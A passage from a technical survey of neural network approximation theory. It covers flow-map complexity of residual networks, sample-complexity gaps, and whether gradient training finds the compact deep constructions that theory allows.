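Along a path $\psi_t$, the ratio of $\dot\psi_t'$ to $\psi_t'$ is the rate of change of $\ln\psi_t'$. The length of the path is therefore the ordinary length of the curve $\ln\psi_t'$, measured by total variation. A straight line is shortest, and adding constants to keep the endpoint at 1 costs nothing. Hence

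$$d_{\mathcal F}(\psi_1,\psi_2)=\mathrm{TV}(\ln\psi_1'-\ln\psi_2'),\qquad C_{\mathcal F}(\psi)=\mathrm{TV}(\ln\psi').$$

For a smooth map the complexity equals $\int_0^1|\psi''/\psi'|\,dx$. It is finite exactly when the slope has bounded variation and stays above some positive constant.

For a similar family of layers, Li and colleagues gave an upper bound with the extra terms $|\ln\psi'(0)|+|\ln\psi'(1)|$. The logarithm of the slope of the map $(e^x-1)/(e-1)$ is $x$ plus a constant, so the map's complexity is 1, while the earlier bound gives 2.

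Sample points provide lower bounds. Cheng and colleagues prove that the least time for steering $m$ points to their targets never exceeds $d_{\mathcal F}$ and converges to it as the points fill the domain. For a single point in the one-dimensional family, the least time is easy to compute. A map that sends $x$ to $y>x$ has average slope $y/x$ on the left of $x$ and $(1-y)/(1-x)$ on the right, so its complexity is at least

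$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}-\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A map with just these two slopes attains the bound. Moving a point from 0.5 to 0.99 takes time 4.6, and moving it to 0.9999 takes 9.2.

### Time, error and the number of layers

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the formula with two families of maps. The first is $\psi_\varepsilon(x)=\varepsilon x+x^2$. (Dividing by $1+\varepsilon$ makes it end at 1 and does not change the complexity.) The slope rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+2$, so

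$$C_{\mathcal F}(\psi_\varepsilon)=\int_0^1\frac{2}{\varepsilon+2x}\,dx=\ln\Bigl(1+\frac2\varepsilon\Bigr).$$

The paper prints twice this value. In either version the complexity tends to infinity as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

The second family is

$$\xi_n(x)=x+\frac{\sin(n\pi x)}{2n\pi}.$$

The slope of $\xi_n$ swings $n$ times between $\tfrac32$ and $\tfrac12$, and each swing changes the logarithm of the slope by $\ln3$. The complexity is therefore exactly $n\ln3$, compared with the paper's lower bound of $2n/3$. Cheng and colleagues see this growth as a sign that fast oscillations are hard for flows to approximate. But $\xi_n$ becomes easier to approximate to any fixed accuracy as $n$ grows, because it never differs from the identity by more than $1/(2n\pi)$. For $n=100$, the identity approximates $\xi_n$ with an error below 0.002 and requires no flow time. A time of about 110 becomes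 necessary only as the tolerance tends to zero.

The map $x^2$ has infinite complexity because its slope vanishes at zero, but maps of finite complexity can approximate it to any accuracy. One such map has slope $2h$ up to $x=h$ and slope $2x$ from there on, and is then rescaled to end at 1. Its error is at most $h^2$ and its complexity is $\ln(1/h)$, so a flow of duration $T$ can approximate $x^2$ with an error of at most $e^{-2T}$, or about 0.00005 for $T=5$.

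| Map | Largest distance from the identity | $C_{\mathcal F}$ | Time that is enough for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi_{100}$ | 0.0016 | 110 | 0 |
| $(e^x-1)/(e-1)$ | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| $\psi_{0.01}$, divided by 1.01 | 0.25 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| $x^2$ | 0.25 | infinite | 2.3 |

The counterpart of a classical approximation rate is the smallest error that a flow of duration $T$ can achieve, as a function of $T$. Li and colleagues studied this quantity in one dimension and bounded it by

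$$(e^\gamma-1)\max|\psi'|,$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest uniform distance between $\ln\psi'$ and a function of total variation at most $T$. (They also count the jumps to zero at both ends.) The bound compares slopes and can miss the fact that two maps are close. For $\xi_n$ and $T=0$ it equals 1.5 for every $n$, although the true error is at most $1/(2n\pi)$.

The complexity doesn't measure the number of parameters either. In a residual network with small steps, each layer $x+\tau f(x)$ is an increasing piecewise linear function. An increasing function takes each value only once, so a later layer with two creases adds at most two creases to the whole map. The number of pieces therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, instead of doubling with each layer as in the sawtooth. Approximating $(e^x-1)/(e-1)$ within $10^{-6}$ takes about 250 linear pieces, and therefore more than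 120 layers of two neurons, even though the complexity is only 1. On curved targets, the error of these one-dimensional flows falls no faster with the number of parameters than the error of splines with movable knots.

Folding lets a network represent sawtooths with few parameters, but it requires steps large enough to reverse the order of points, and a flow on the line preserves that order. Li and colleagues justify the limit of small steps with experiments in which the layers of trained residual networks changed their inputs only slightly. They also note that replacing a flow of fixed duration $T$ with $S$ discrete steps gives an error of order $T/S$. Finite complexity guarantees a finite $T$, but the number of steps needed still grows as the tolerance shrinks.

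Complexity can also be measured by the number of maps composed. Cai (2024), in *Vocabulary for Universal Approximation*, proves that, in $d$ dimensions, compositions of maps from a set of $4d^2+12d$ flow maps can approximate every orientation-preserving diffeomorphism uniformly on a compact set. The set contains simple shifts, linear maps and one-sided stretches, each run for time 1 or time $\sqrt2$. Running these flows forwards and backwards gives shorter net times. For example, a shift of about 0.0101 takes 198 shifts by 1 and 140 shifts by $-\sqrt2$, for a total of 338 maps and a total time of about 396.

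A chain of $m$ maps from this set takes about $m\log_2(4d^2+12d)$ bits to describe. In two dimensions the set has 40 members, so each map in the chain takes fewer than six bits. Metric entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the number of maps in Cai's chains. This argument gives no lower bound on the time, because a flow can switch between fields any number of times within a given duration.

### How the distance differs from a norm

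For maps of moderate slope, the one-dimensional complexity is close to a classical quantity. If $\psi'$ lies between $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac1b\int|\psi''|\,dx\le C_{\mathcal F}(\psi)\le\frac1a\int|\psi''|\,dx,$$

and $\int|\psi''|$ is essentially the variation norm for shallow ReLU networks. For $\xi_n$ this integral is $n$, compared with a complexity of $1.1n$.

A map's complexity can be much smaller than its total change of slope when the map is very steep in some places and nearly flat in others. For example, a map may have slope 0.1 everywhere except on an interval of length 0.01 in the middle, where its slope is 90.1. Its total change of slope is 180, but its complexity is $2\ln901\approx13.6$. Slopes multiply under composition, so the time a flow needs grows only in proportion to their logarithms. Flow-induced norms do not grow logarithmically, because they are at least as large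 as the steepest slope.

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that $\mathrm{TV}(\ln\psi_1'-\ln\psi_2')$ is not a norm of $\psi_1-\psi_2$, and present this as a basic difference from linear approximation. It is, however, a norm of the difference between $\ln\psi_1'$ and $\ln\psi_2'$, if functions that differ by a constant count as equal. Every function of bounded variation is the logarithm of some admissible slope, up to a constant. In these coordinates the reachable maps fill a linear space, and straight lines are shortest paths. The inequality for compositions follows from

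$$\ln(f\circ g)'=(\ln f')\circ g+\ln g',$$

because rearranging the interval by $g$ does not change the total variation of the first term. In one dimension, then, the distance is a norm after a nonlinear change of variables.

The rotations of a sphere are a counterexample. If $\mathcal F$ contains all rotations of speed at most 1, the distance between two rotations is the angle of the turn that leads from one to the other. A steady turn about any axis returns to its starting point after time $2\pi$, whereas a straight line in a normed space never returns. Therefore, no change of variables can turn this distance into a norm.

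The example also shows how the distance depends on the layers. If $\mathcal F$ contains only turns about the three coordinate axes, in both directions, the distance for a turn by $\theta$ lies between $\theta$ and $\sqrt3\,\theta$. Cheng and colleagues obtain the upper bound from a steady turn, which need not be the shortest path. For a turn by 120 degrees about the diagonal $(1,1,1)$, the bounds are 2.09 and 3.63, but two quarter turns about coordinate axes produce the same rotation in time $\pi\approx3.14$.

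Flows and the deep networks that Gribonval and colleagues studied are both compositions, but flows have a distance while the networks have a quasi-norm. They differ because the sum of two networks is a wider network, whereas flows in a fixed dimension have no extra dimensions in which to run side by side and no final layer to add their outputs.

If the dimension may grow and a linear map may read out the result, flows can also be added. Each flow acts on its own copy of the input, and the readout adds the two results. The time needed for the sum is at most the sum of the two times. Composition therefore does not by itself rule out measuring complexity with a norm. Cheng and colleagues' contrast with linear spaces applies to invertible maps of a fixed domain, the setting of their theorem.

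### Flows with extra dimensions

Extra coordinates also let flows approximate functions that are not invertible. Cheng and colleagues prove this for functions $f$ from $\mathbb R^d$ to $\mathbb R^d$ with at least $d+2$ continuous derivatives. For any compact set of inputs, there are a time $T$ and two linear maps, one into $2d$ dimensions and one back, such that flows of duration $T$ applied between the two maps approximate $f$ as closely as desired. The same $T$ works for every tolerance, whereas some earlier constructions need more time as the tolerance shrinks.

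The proof places a scaled copy of the input in the first $d$ coordinates and zeros in the others. It then applies the shear

$$(u,v)\mapsto(u,\ v+\kappa f(u/\lambda))$$

and reads out $v/\kappa$, where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are scale factors. Since $u$ does not move, the velocity of $v$ stays constant along the path. The flow adds up the neurons of a shallow network one after another and never applies one part of $f$ to the output of another. The required $d+2$ derivatives likewise come from a theorem about shallow networks in $2d$ variables. The result shows that these flows can reproduce shallow approximations, but it provides no evidence that composition helps.

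The time in this theorem also carries little information. The shear takes a time proportional to $\kappa$, and the readout can divide by a $\kappa$ as small as we like, so the theorem holds for every $T>0$. $T$ becomes a useful measure only if the readout has bounded size. A smaller problem is that the fields in the control family as printed are ReLU outputs multiplied by a cutoff, so their components are never negative. The proof also uses the negatives of these fields, which have to be added to the family.

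Flows can benefit from composition when the target is built in stages. One example is the sawtooth $h_{20}$, which applies the tent map 20 times. The flow has 21 coordinates, which start with the input in the first and zeros in the rest, and each field adds one neuron's output to one coordinate. If $z$ is the current coordinate, adding $2\sigma(z)-4\sigma(z-\tfrac12)$ to the next one computes one tent map and takes time $2+4=6$. After 20 stages, the last coordinate equals $h_{20}(x)$, and the total time is 120.

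In this example, the inequality for compositions gives a short time for a function with very large norms. The earlier coordinates keep their values, so the full map is invertible even though the sawtooth is not. Each stage requires one extra dimension. Even without that restriction, a flow whose fields have Lipschitz constant 1 would need at least time $\ln 2^{20}\approx13.9$ to produce a function this steep.

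### Layer normalisation on a circle

Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard size. Cheng and colleagues model this by keeping the state on the unit circle. Each layer computes the field $W\sigma(Ax+b)$ in the plane, with bounded weights and the same fixed number $b$ added in both coordinates, and then removes the component perpendicular to the circle. There is no exact formula for the distance here, so the example tests whether the theorem can still give estimates.

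With $v=u\circ\psi^{-1}$ as the required velocity, they bound the local norm by

$$C_1\|v'''\|_{L^2}+C_2\max|v|,$$

where the constants depend on $b$. The proof writes $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$ as weighted sums of rotated copies of one neuron, $\sigma(\cos\theta-b)$. In terms of Fourier series, this means dividing the coefficients of the target by those of the neuron. If the neuron's coefficients are no smaller than order $n^{-3}$ at frequency $n$, three derivatives of the velocity are enough to pay for the division.

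The stated condition on $b$, that $b=\cos\beta$ with $\beta/\pi$ irrational, is too weak for this argument. For $b=1/\sqrt6$, $\beta/\pi$ is irrational, but the neuron's coefficient at frequency 4 is zero, so no sum of rotated copies can contain that frequency. The proof makes the stronger assumption that $\beta/\pi$ is a quadratic irrational (an irrational root of a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients). Even with this assumption, it discards a remainder of order $n^{-3}$, the same order as the lower bound it needs.

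To estimate the distance between two maps of the circle, Cheng and colleagues integrate the local bound along the straight line between them. The resulting estimate depends on the ratio $\rho=\psi_1'/\psi_2'$, its first two derivatives, and the largest gap between the maps. The estimate is small if the slopes of the two maps are nearly proportional and $\rho$ stays away from zero. The printed inequality omits a square root that appears earlier in the calculation. Without it, the main term shrinks like the square of a small displacement, which is too fast for a distance based on a local norm.

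Any path gives an upper bound on the distance, but the straight line may be far from the shortest path. Lower bounds require an argument about all paths. Sample points can provide such bounds, as in one dimension, but Cheng and colleagues do not calculate any for the circle. The example therefore shows that some maps are reachable in a moderate time, but does not identify maps that are hard for normalised layers.

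### Probability distributions and other starting maps

An increasing map $\psi$ of $[0,1]$ onto itself is also the cumulative distribution function of a probability distribution with density $p=\psi'$. In these terms the one-dimensional distance is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\psi_1,\psi_2)=\int_0^1\bigl|(\ln p_1)'-(\ln p_2)'\bigr|\,dx.$$

The function $(\ln p)'$ is called the score of the distribution. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, learn scores from data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference between the scores of two distributions indicates how hard it is for a flow to transform one into the other.

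If one of the distributions is uniform, this is exactly right, because the uniform distribution corresponds to the identity and a map is as complex as its inverse. In general, the increasing map that carries the first distribution to the second is $G=\psi_2^{-1}\circ\psi_1$, and its complexity is

$$\int_0^1\bigl|(\ln p_1)'(x)-(\ln p_2)'(G(x))\,G'(x)\bigr|\,dx.$$

This compares the scores at points that $G$ matches, while the distance between $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ compares them at the same $x$, so the two integrals generally differ.

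Both integrals also give unlikely regions full weight. For example, transforming the uniform distribution into a bell curve centred at 0.5 with standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1, takes a time of 25. Of this, 16 comes from the regions more than three standard deviations from the centre, which contain about 0.3 per cent of the probability. A flow that did not reproduce these tails would need much less time and produce almost the same samples.

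In higher dimensions, many different maps can carry one distribution to another. Flow matching, a method for training generative models, lets the designer choose among them. Cheng and colleagues propose comparing these maps by their distance from the identity, since a closer map might be easier for the layers to approximate. They do not work out an example, and they leave the connection with scores in higher dimensions to future research.

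Their last suggestion concerns where a network starts. Most residual networks begin close to the identity, but the time to reach a target $\psi$ from another map $\psi_0$ is $d_{\mathcal F}(\psi,\psi_0)$, which may be smaller than the distance from the identity and can be finite even when that distance is infinite. On $[0,1]$, for instance, a flow can approximate a decreasing map if it starts from $1-x$, but not if it starts from the identity. The distance does not include the work of computing $\psi_0$, and it is zero if the network starts from the target itself, so a fair comparison of starting maps would also have to count the complexity of $\psi_0$, for example by its number of parameters or bits.

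## Whether training finds the short compositions

Most of the small networks described so far come from proofs that give their weights explicitly. In practice, the weights come from training, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the error on sample data. A short composition is useful only if the samples contain enough information to identify it and the adjustments lead towards it.

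### Pieces in trained networks

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared. They also proved that networks with random weights have far fewer pieces than the maximum.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. A neuron adds a breakpoint wherever its incoming signal $z(x)$ crosses a threshold $b$. If $b$ is random with density at most $C_b$, the expected number of crossings on an interval $I$ is at most

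$$C_b\int_I|z'(x)|\,dx.$$

If the average slope of the signals is at most $C_g$, then $N$ neurons add at most $N\,C_b\,C_g\,|I|$ breakpoints on average. Depth affects this bound only through the slopes, which double at every layer of the sawtooth network but stay moderate in wide networks with the usual random starting weights.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 95 to 98 per cent of the test images correctly. The number of pieces along lines through the space of images started close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed near its starting value throughout.

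Recognising digits may not require many pieces, so in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) the same two researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each still had roughly 96 pieces along a line, one per neuron, although composing three zigzags of 32 pieces each gives 32,768 pieces. When the task was to memorise random labels for points in the plane, the number of regions began near $96^2/2=4{,}608$ and grew by only a small factor before the task became too hard and training failed.

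If training leaves the number of pieces proportional to the number of neurons, the network's error on curved targets decreases no faster with the number of neurons than the error of a spline with movable knots decreases with its number of pieces. The trained network therefore cannot achieve the exponential accuracy of the sawtooth construction.

The measurements date from 2019 and cover small, fully connected networks. Counting all the regions of a large network is impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under most definitions of a region, even approximating the number of regions is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

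Whether training finds the short compositions depends at least partly on the starting weights. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restrict the weights so that a network with $k$ layers starts with exactly $2^k$ linear pieces and keeps them throughout training. On convex functions of one variable, the trained networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than networks with random starting weights. Convex functions suit this method unusually well because the parabola is a sum of sawtooths. The extension to other functions is preliminary.

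### How many samples it takes

Even a perfect training algorithm has only samples of the target, and these can miss the narrow spikes that small networks produce. Among $m$ sample points in the $d$-dimensional cube, there is always an empty ball with a radius of order $m^{-1/d}$. A spike inside that ball and its negative give the same samples, so no algorithm can distinguish them. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, consider functions that networks with $n$ weights approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$. They prove that the guaranteed uniform error falls more slowly than $m^{-1/d}$, however large $\alpha$ is. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing a uniform error of 0.01 therefore takes more than $10^{20}$ samples, ignoring constants. If the depth is unlimited, no rate $m^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 0$ can be guaranteed.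 For polynomials on the usual smoothness classes, by contrast, the error falls at the same rate in the number of samples as in the number of coefficients.

A spike contributes much less to the error in $L^2$. It occupies a volume of order $1/m$, so its norm is smaller than its height by a factor of order $m^{-1/2}$, and the argument rules out only exponents above $\tfrac12+\tfrac1d$. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, prove the corresponding bound $\tfrac1p+\tfrac1d$ for every $L^p$. In the other direction, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some algorithm comes close to the exponent $\tfrac12$ when $\alpha$ is large and the depth grows slowly. An average error of 0.01 then takes on the order of 10,000 samples in any dimension, again ignoring constants.

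That algorithm may take far too long to run. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) also finds that the number of samples needed is manageable when error is measured in $L^2$ but not in the uniform norm. It cites a result about statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. To learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers and polynomial width to high $L^2$ accuracy, such an algorithm needs more than polynomially many samples or extremely precise averages.

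All these are worst-case bounds for an algorithm whose only prior information is that a small network exists. Hierarchical targets with smooth parts contain no such spikes, and Schmidt-Hieber's faster rates for them are consistent with the bounds.

### Trained networks against polynomials

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, measured what training achieves on functions with known approximation rates. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on up to about a thousand random samples, repeating each experiment on 20 data sets. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, a practical form of best $n$-term approximation that approximates a function by a sum of a few terms from a dictionary of about 3,000 polynomials.

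On the smooth eight-variable function

$$\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac1{64}(\cos x_1+\dots+\cos x_8)\Bigr),$$

the networks reached at most three correct digits and the polynomials nearly eight. On a less smooth function of eight variables the order reversed. The polynomials had a relative error of about 0.02, and the error of the best networks was about five times smaller. The third kind of target equals 1 on one side of a slanted plane and 0 on the other. In two and four dimensions compressed sensing did not converge at all, while the networks reached up to two digits.

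The setup of the first comparison favours the polynomials. The polynomial method ran in double precision, and Adcock and Dexter set its error tolerance using the target's true coefficients. Most of the networks ran in single precision, and their training stopped at a mean squared error of $5\times10^{-7}$, which means a typical error of 0.0007. But even networks trained in double precision to a tolerance of $5\times10^{-16}$ typically had fewer than four digits of accuracy on new points.

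The jump is the most direct example of a small network that exists but that training fails to find. With $s=x_1+\dots+x_d$, the two neurons in $\sigma(Ks)-\sigma(Ks-1)$ approximate the jump as closely as desired in $L^2$ if $K$ is large enough. In the experiments, the weights never grew large enough. They started near zero, and the step size shrank during training, so Adcock and Dexter suggest that the algorithm may never reach the accurate solutions.

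They also proved that a suitable architecture and training procedure can match compressed sensing on analytic functions, so the limit on accuracy comes from the standard way of training. But the network in that proof imitates polynomials, so it does no better than polynomials and, like them, fails on functions with jumps. Removing the limit this way therefore gives up the flexibility that made networks useful on the rougher targets.

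### Why extreme separations leave no gradient

Gradient descent fails on some targets from the first step. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) links this failure to depth separation. A class of networks weakly approximates a family of targets if it beats a trivial predictor by at least the inverse of a polynomial. The paper proves that if depth-3 networks, even very wide ones, cannot weakly approximate the targets, then gradient descent on a deeper network from standard random weights barely reduces the error in polynomially many steps. This holds even if the deeper network can represent the targets exactly. The sawtooth is one of the paper's examples.

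A calculation shows what goes wrong. For a network $g_\theta$ and target $f$, the derivative of the squared error $\tfrac12E(g_\theta-f)^2$ with respect to one weight is

$$E\bigl[(g_\theta-f)\,\partial_ig_\theta\bigr].$$

The target affects the derivative of the loss only through its average product with $\partial_ig_\theta$. The sawtooth $h_k$ has average $\tfrac12$ over every tooth. If $\partial_ig_\theta$ has slope at most $\Lambda$ as a function of the input, it hardly changes across a tooth of width $2^{1-k}$, so replacing $h_k$ by the constant $\tfrac12$ changes the derivative of the loss by at most $\Lambda2^{-k-2}$. For $k=20$ and $\Lambda=1$ that is $2.4\times10^{-7}$, while the random error of an average over a million samples is typically of order $10^{-3}$, so gradient descent behaves as if the target were constant. Training does not start near the correct weights, where $\Lambda$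 is very large and the derivative becomes informative.

The same cancellation affects Safran's targets for adjacent depths, which have average $\tfrac12$ on each of their tiny cubes. This happens because a lower bound is strongest when no shallow network approximates the target noticeably better than a constant does, which makes the target nearly uncorrelated with all shallow networks. At the start of training, a shallow network can usually approximate the functions $\partial_ig_\theta$, so the target is also nearly uncorrelated with the effect of any small change in the weights.

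Malach and colleagues also prove that an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a class only if some kernel method weakly approximates it. Kernel methods are linear in a fixed, possibly very large, set of features. The result implies that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn parities on an unknown set of bits, although a small network can compute any one parity.

Training may still succeed when the separation between deep and shallow networks is weaker. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied this on fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by repeatedly removing the middle of every remaining interval. The network has to classify whether a point is in the set left after $n$ steps or in one of the gaps. A network of depth $2n+1$ and width 10 can do this by folding the set's smaller copies onto one another. For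 $n=60$, a depth-3 network that makes no errors needs a width of at least 380,000.

Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative examples lie. If half of them lie in the first, widest gap, a network that recognises only this gap is right on 75 per cent of a balanced data set, and each further level improves its accuracy. If they all lie in the narrowest gaps, only the full construction does much better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved for one fractal distribution that gradient methods are likely to fail in the second case, and conjectured that this holds generally.

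### A hierarchy that gradient training can learn

Until 2026, proofs that training itself benefits from depth mostly compared networks with one and two hidden layers. For example, *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that networks with two hidden layers can learn the indicator function of a ball, which networks with one hidden layer cannot learn efficiently. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) proves a separation in which the required depth grows with the number of inputs.

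Their targets take $d=2^L$ inputs equal to $\pm1$. With eight inputs, the first level of the simplest target is $f_1=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8$, the second is $f_2=x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8$, and the third is the product of all eight. In general,

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}2^{-(L-l)/2}f_l.$$

The weights give each level an equal share $1/L$ of the squared norm. The other targets in the class pair the inputs, and then the products, in a different order at each level, and the learner does not know the order. The highest products alone would be parities and would give no useful gradient at the start. With the lower levels included, the learner can detect the pairs in $f_1$ from the start and then find each product in $f_2$ by combining two of those pairs.

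The training procedure follows this order. Each layer takes the original inputs and the products kept from the previous layer, and forms all products of up to two of them. Its weights start at zero. The algorithm fits them one at a time by gradient descent on fresh samples, sets small weights to zero, and passes the remaining products to the next layer. If a product appears twice, fitting the first copy accounts for its contribution to the target, so the second gets a negligible weight. Removing these duplicates keeps the list of products short. With 1,024 inputs, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates, compared with $4.5\times10^{10}$ products of four inputs alone.

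Fixed bases approximate this class poorly. A basis of a million functions can include every product of two inputs and the product of all 1,024, but only a tiny fraction of the $3\times10^{19}$ orthogonal products of eight inputs, of which each target contains 128. Extending the counting argument for parities to all intermediate levels gives an average squared error of at least 0.79 for targets of norm 1. Kernel regression on a million samples has the same limit, because its prediction is a weighted sum of a million functions that depend only on the sample points.

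The sample bound for the deep network is polynomial but very large. For 1,024 inputs, the printed condition requires around $10^{35}$ samples per layer before constants and logarithms. This looks pessimistic, because the smallest coefficient is 0.014, and about a million samples should be enough to distinguish that from noise. Even with $10^{35}$ samples, kernel regression would still do worse than the deep network, because it would miss almost all of the products of 32 to 512 inputs, which account for half of the squared norm.

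The proof of the lower bound for shallower networks replaces each activation with a polynomial. If the number of layers is fixed, the activations are smooth and the weight matrices barely stretch any vector, the whole network is close to a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt d$. At least a third of the target's squared norm comes from products of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs, none of which appear in such a polynomial. The network therefore has an $L^2$ error of at least $\tfrac14$ for large enough $d$.

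"Large enough" here means extremely large. For two hidden layers and with all constants set to 1, the bound on the degree is $(\ln d)^{60}$, which drops below $\sqrt d$ only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{349}$. The theorem separates the depths only for networks with small weight matrices, because the zigzag formula for parities gives a shallow ReLU network that computes the entire target exactly with at most $Ld$ neurons, or 10,240 for 1,024 inputs. That network has about $2d^2$ nonzero inner weights, while a deep one needs only $d-1$ small multiplications, so the saving in parameters is polynomial. The trained deep network satisfies the limit on the weights after conversion to a standard architecture with $L+3$ layers.

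Ren and colleagues prove the positive result for a much wider class, in which every product in the target combines a bounded number of earlier ones. Their learner has multiplication built in and trains one layer at a time. They leave ordinary training, in which all layers are trained together, as an open problem. They also list other recent guarantees for hierarchical targets. In 2025 and 2026, groups around Jason Lee and Florent Krzakala studied compositions that three-layer networks or step-by-step spectral methods can learn. Amit Daniely and Joan Bruna each published a model of deeper hierarchies in 2026. According to Ren and colleagues, none of the earlier guarantees includes a proof that networks of every constant depth fail.

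### Which savings training can reach

The best-supported saving in parameters comes from adapting features to the target, and it does not require depth. Malach and colleagues cite proofs that kernel methods cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron in high dimensions, while gradient descent on a shallow network can learn one.

The evidence that training finds compositions is strongest for short hierarchies with a detectable signal at each level. Besides the theorems, some experiments support this directly. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* describes earlier experiments in which depth-3 networks learned ball indicators better than depth-2 networks with many more weights. Adcock and Dexter found that ten layers of 20 neurons did far better than one layer of 40 on their rougher eight-variable function, but this comparison is less conclusive because the deeper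 network also had at least twice as many parameters. Hanin and Rolnick mention that Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones, often successfully. In such cases, depth may have made the function easier to find without being necessary to represent it.

No one has shown that ordinary training achieves the exponential savings from repeated folding or the doubled rates on smooth functions. The doubled rates require weights that store long strings of digits. These experiments give no evidence that gradient descent finds such weights, and networks that stop at four correct digits do not reach the accuracy that these constructions offer.
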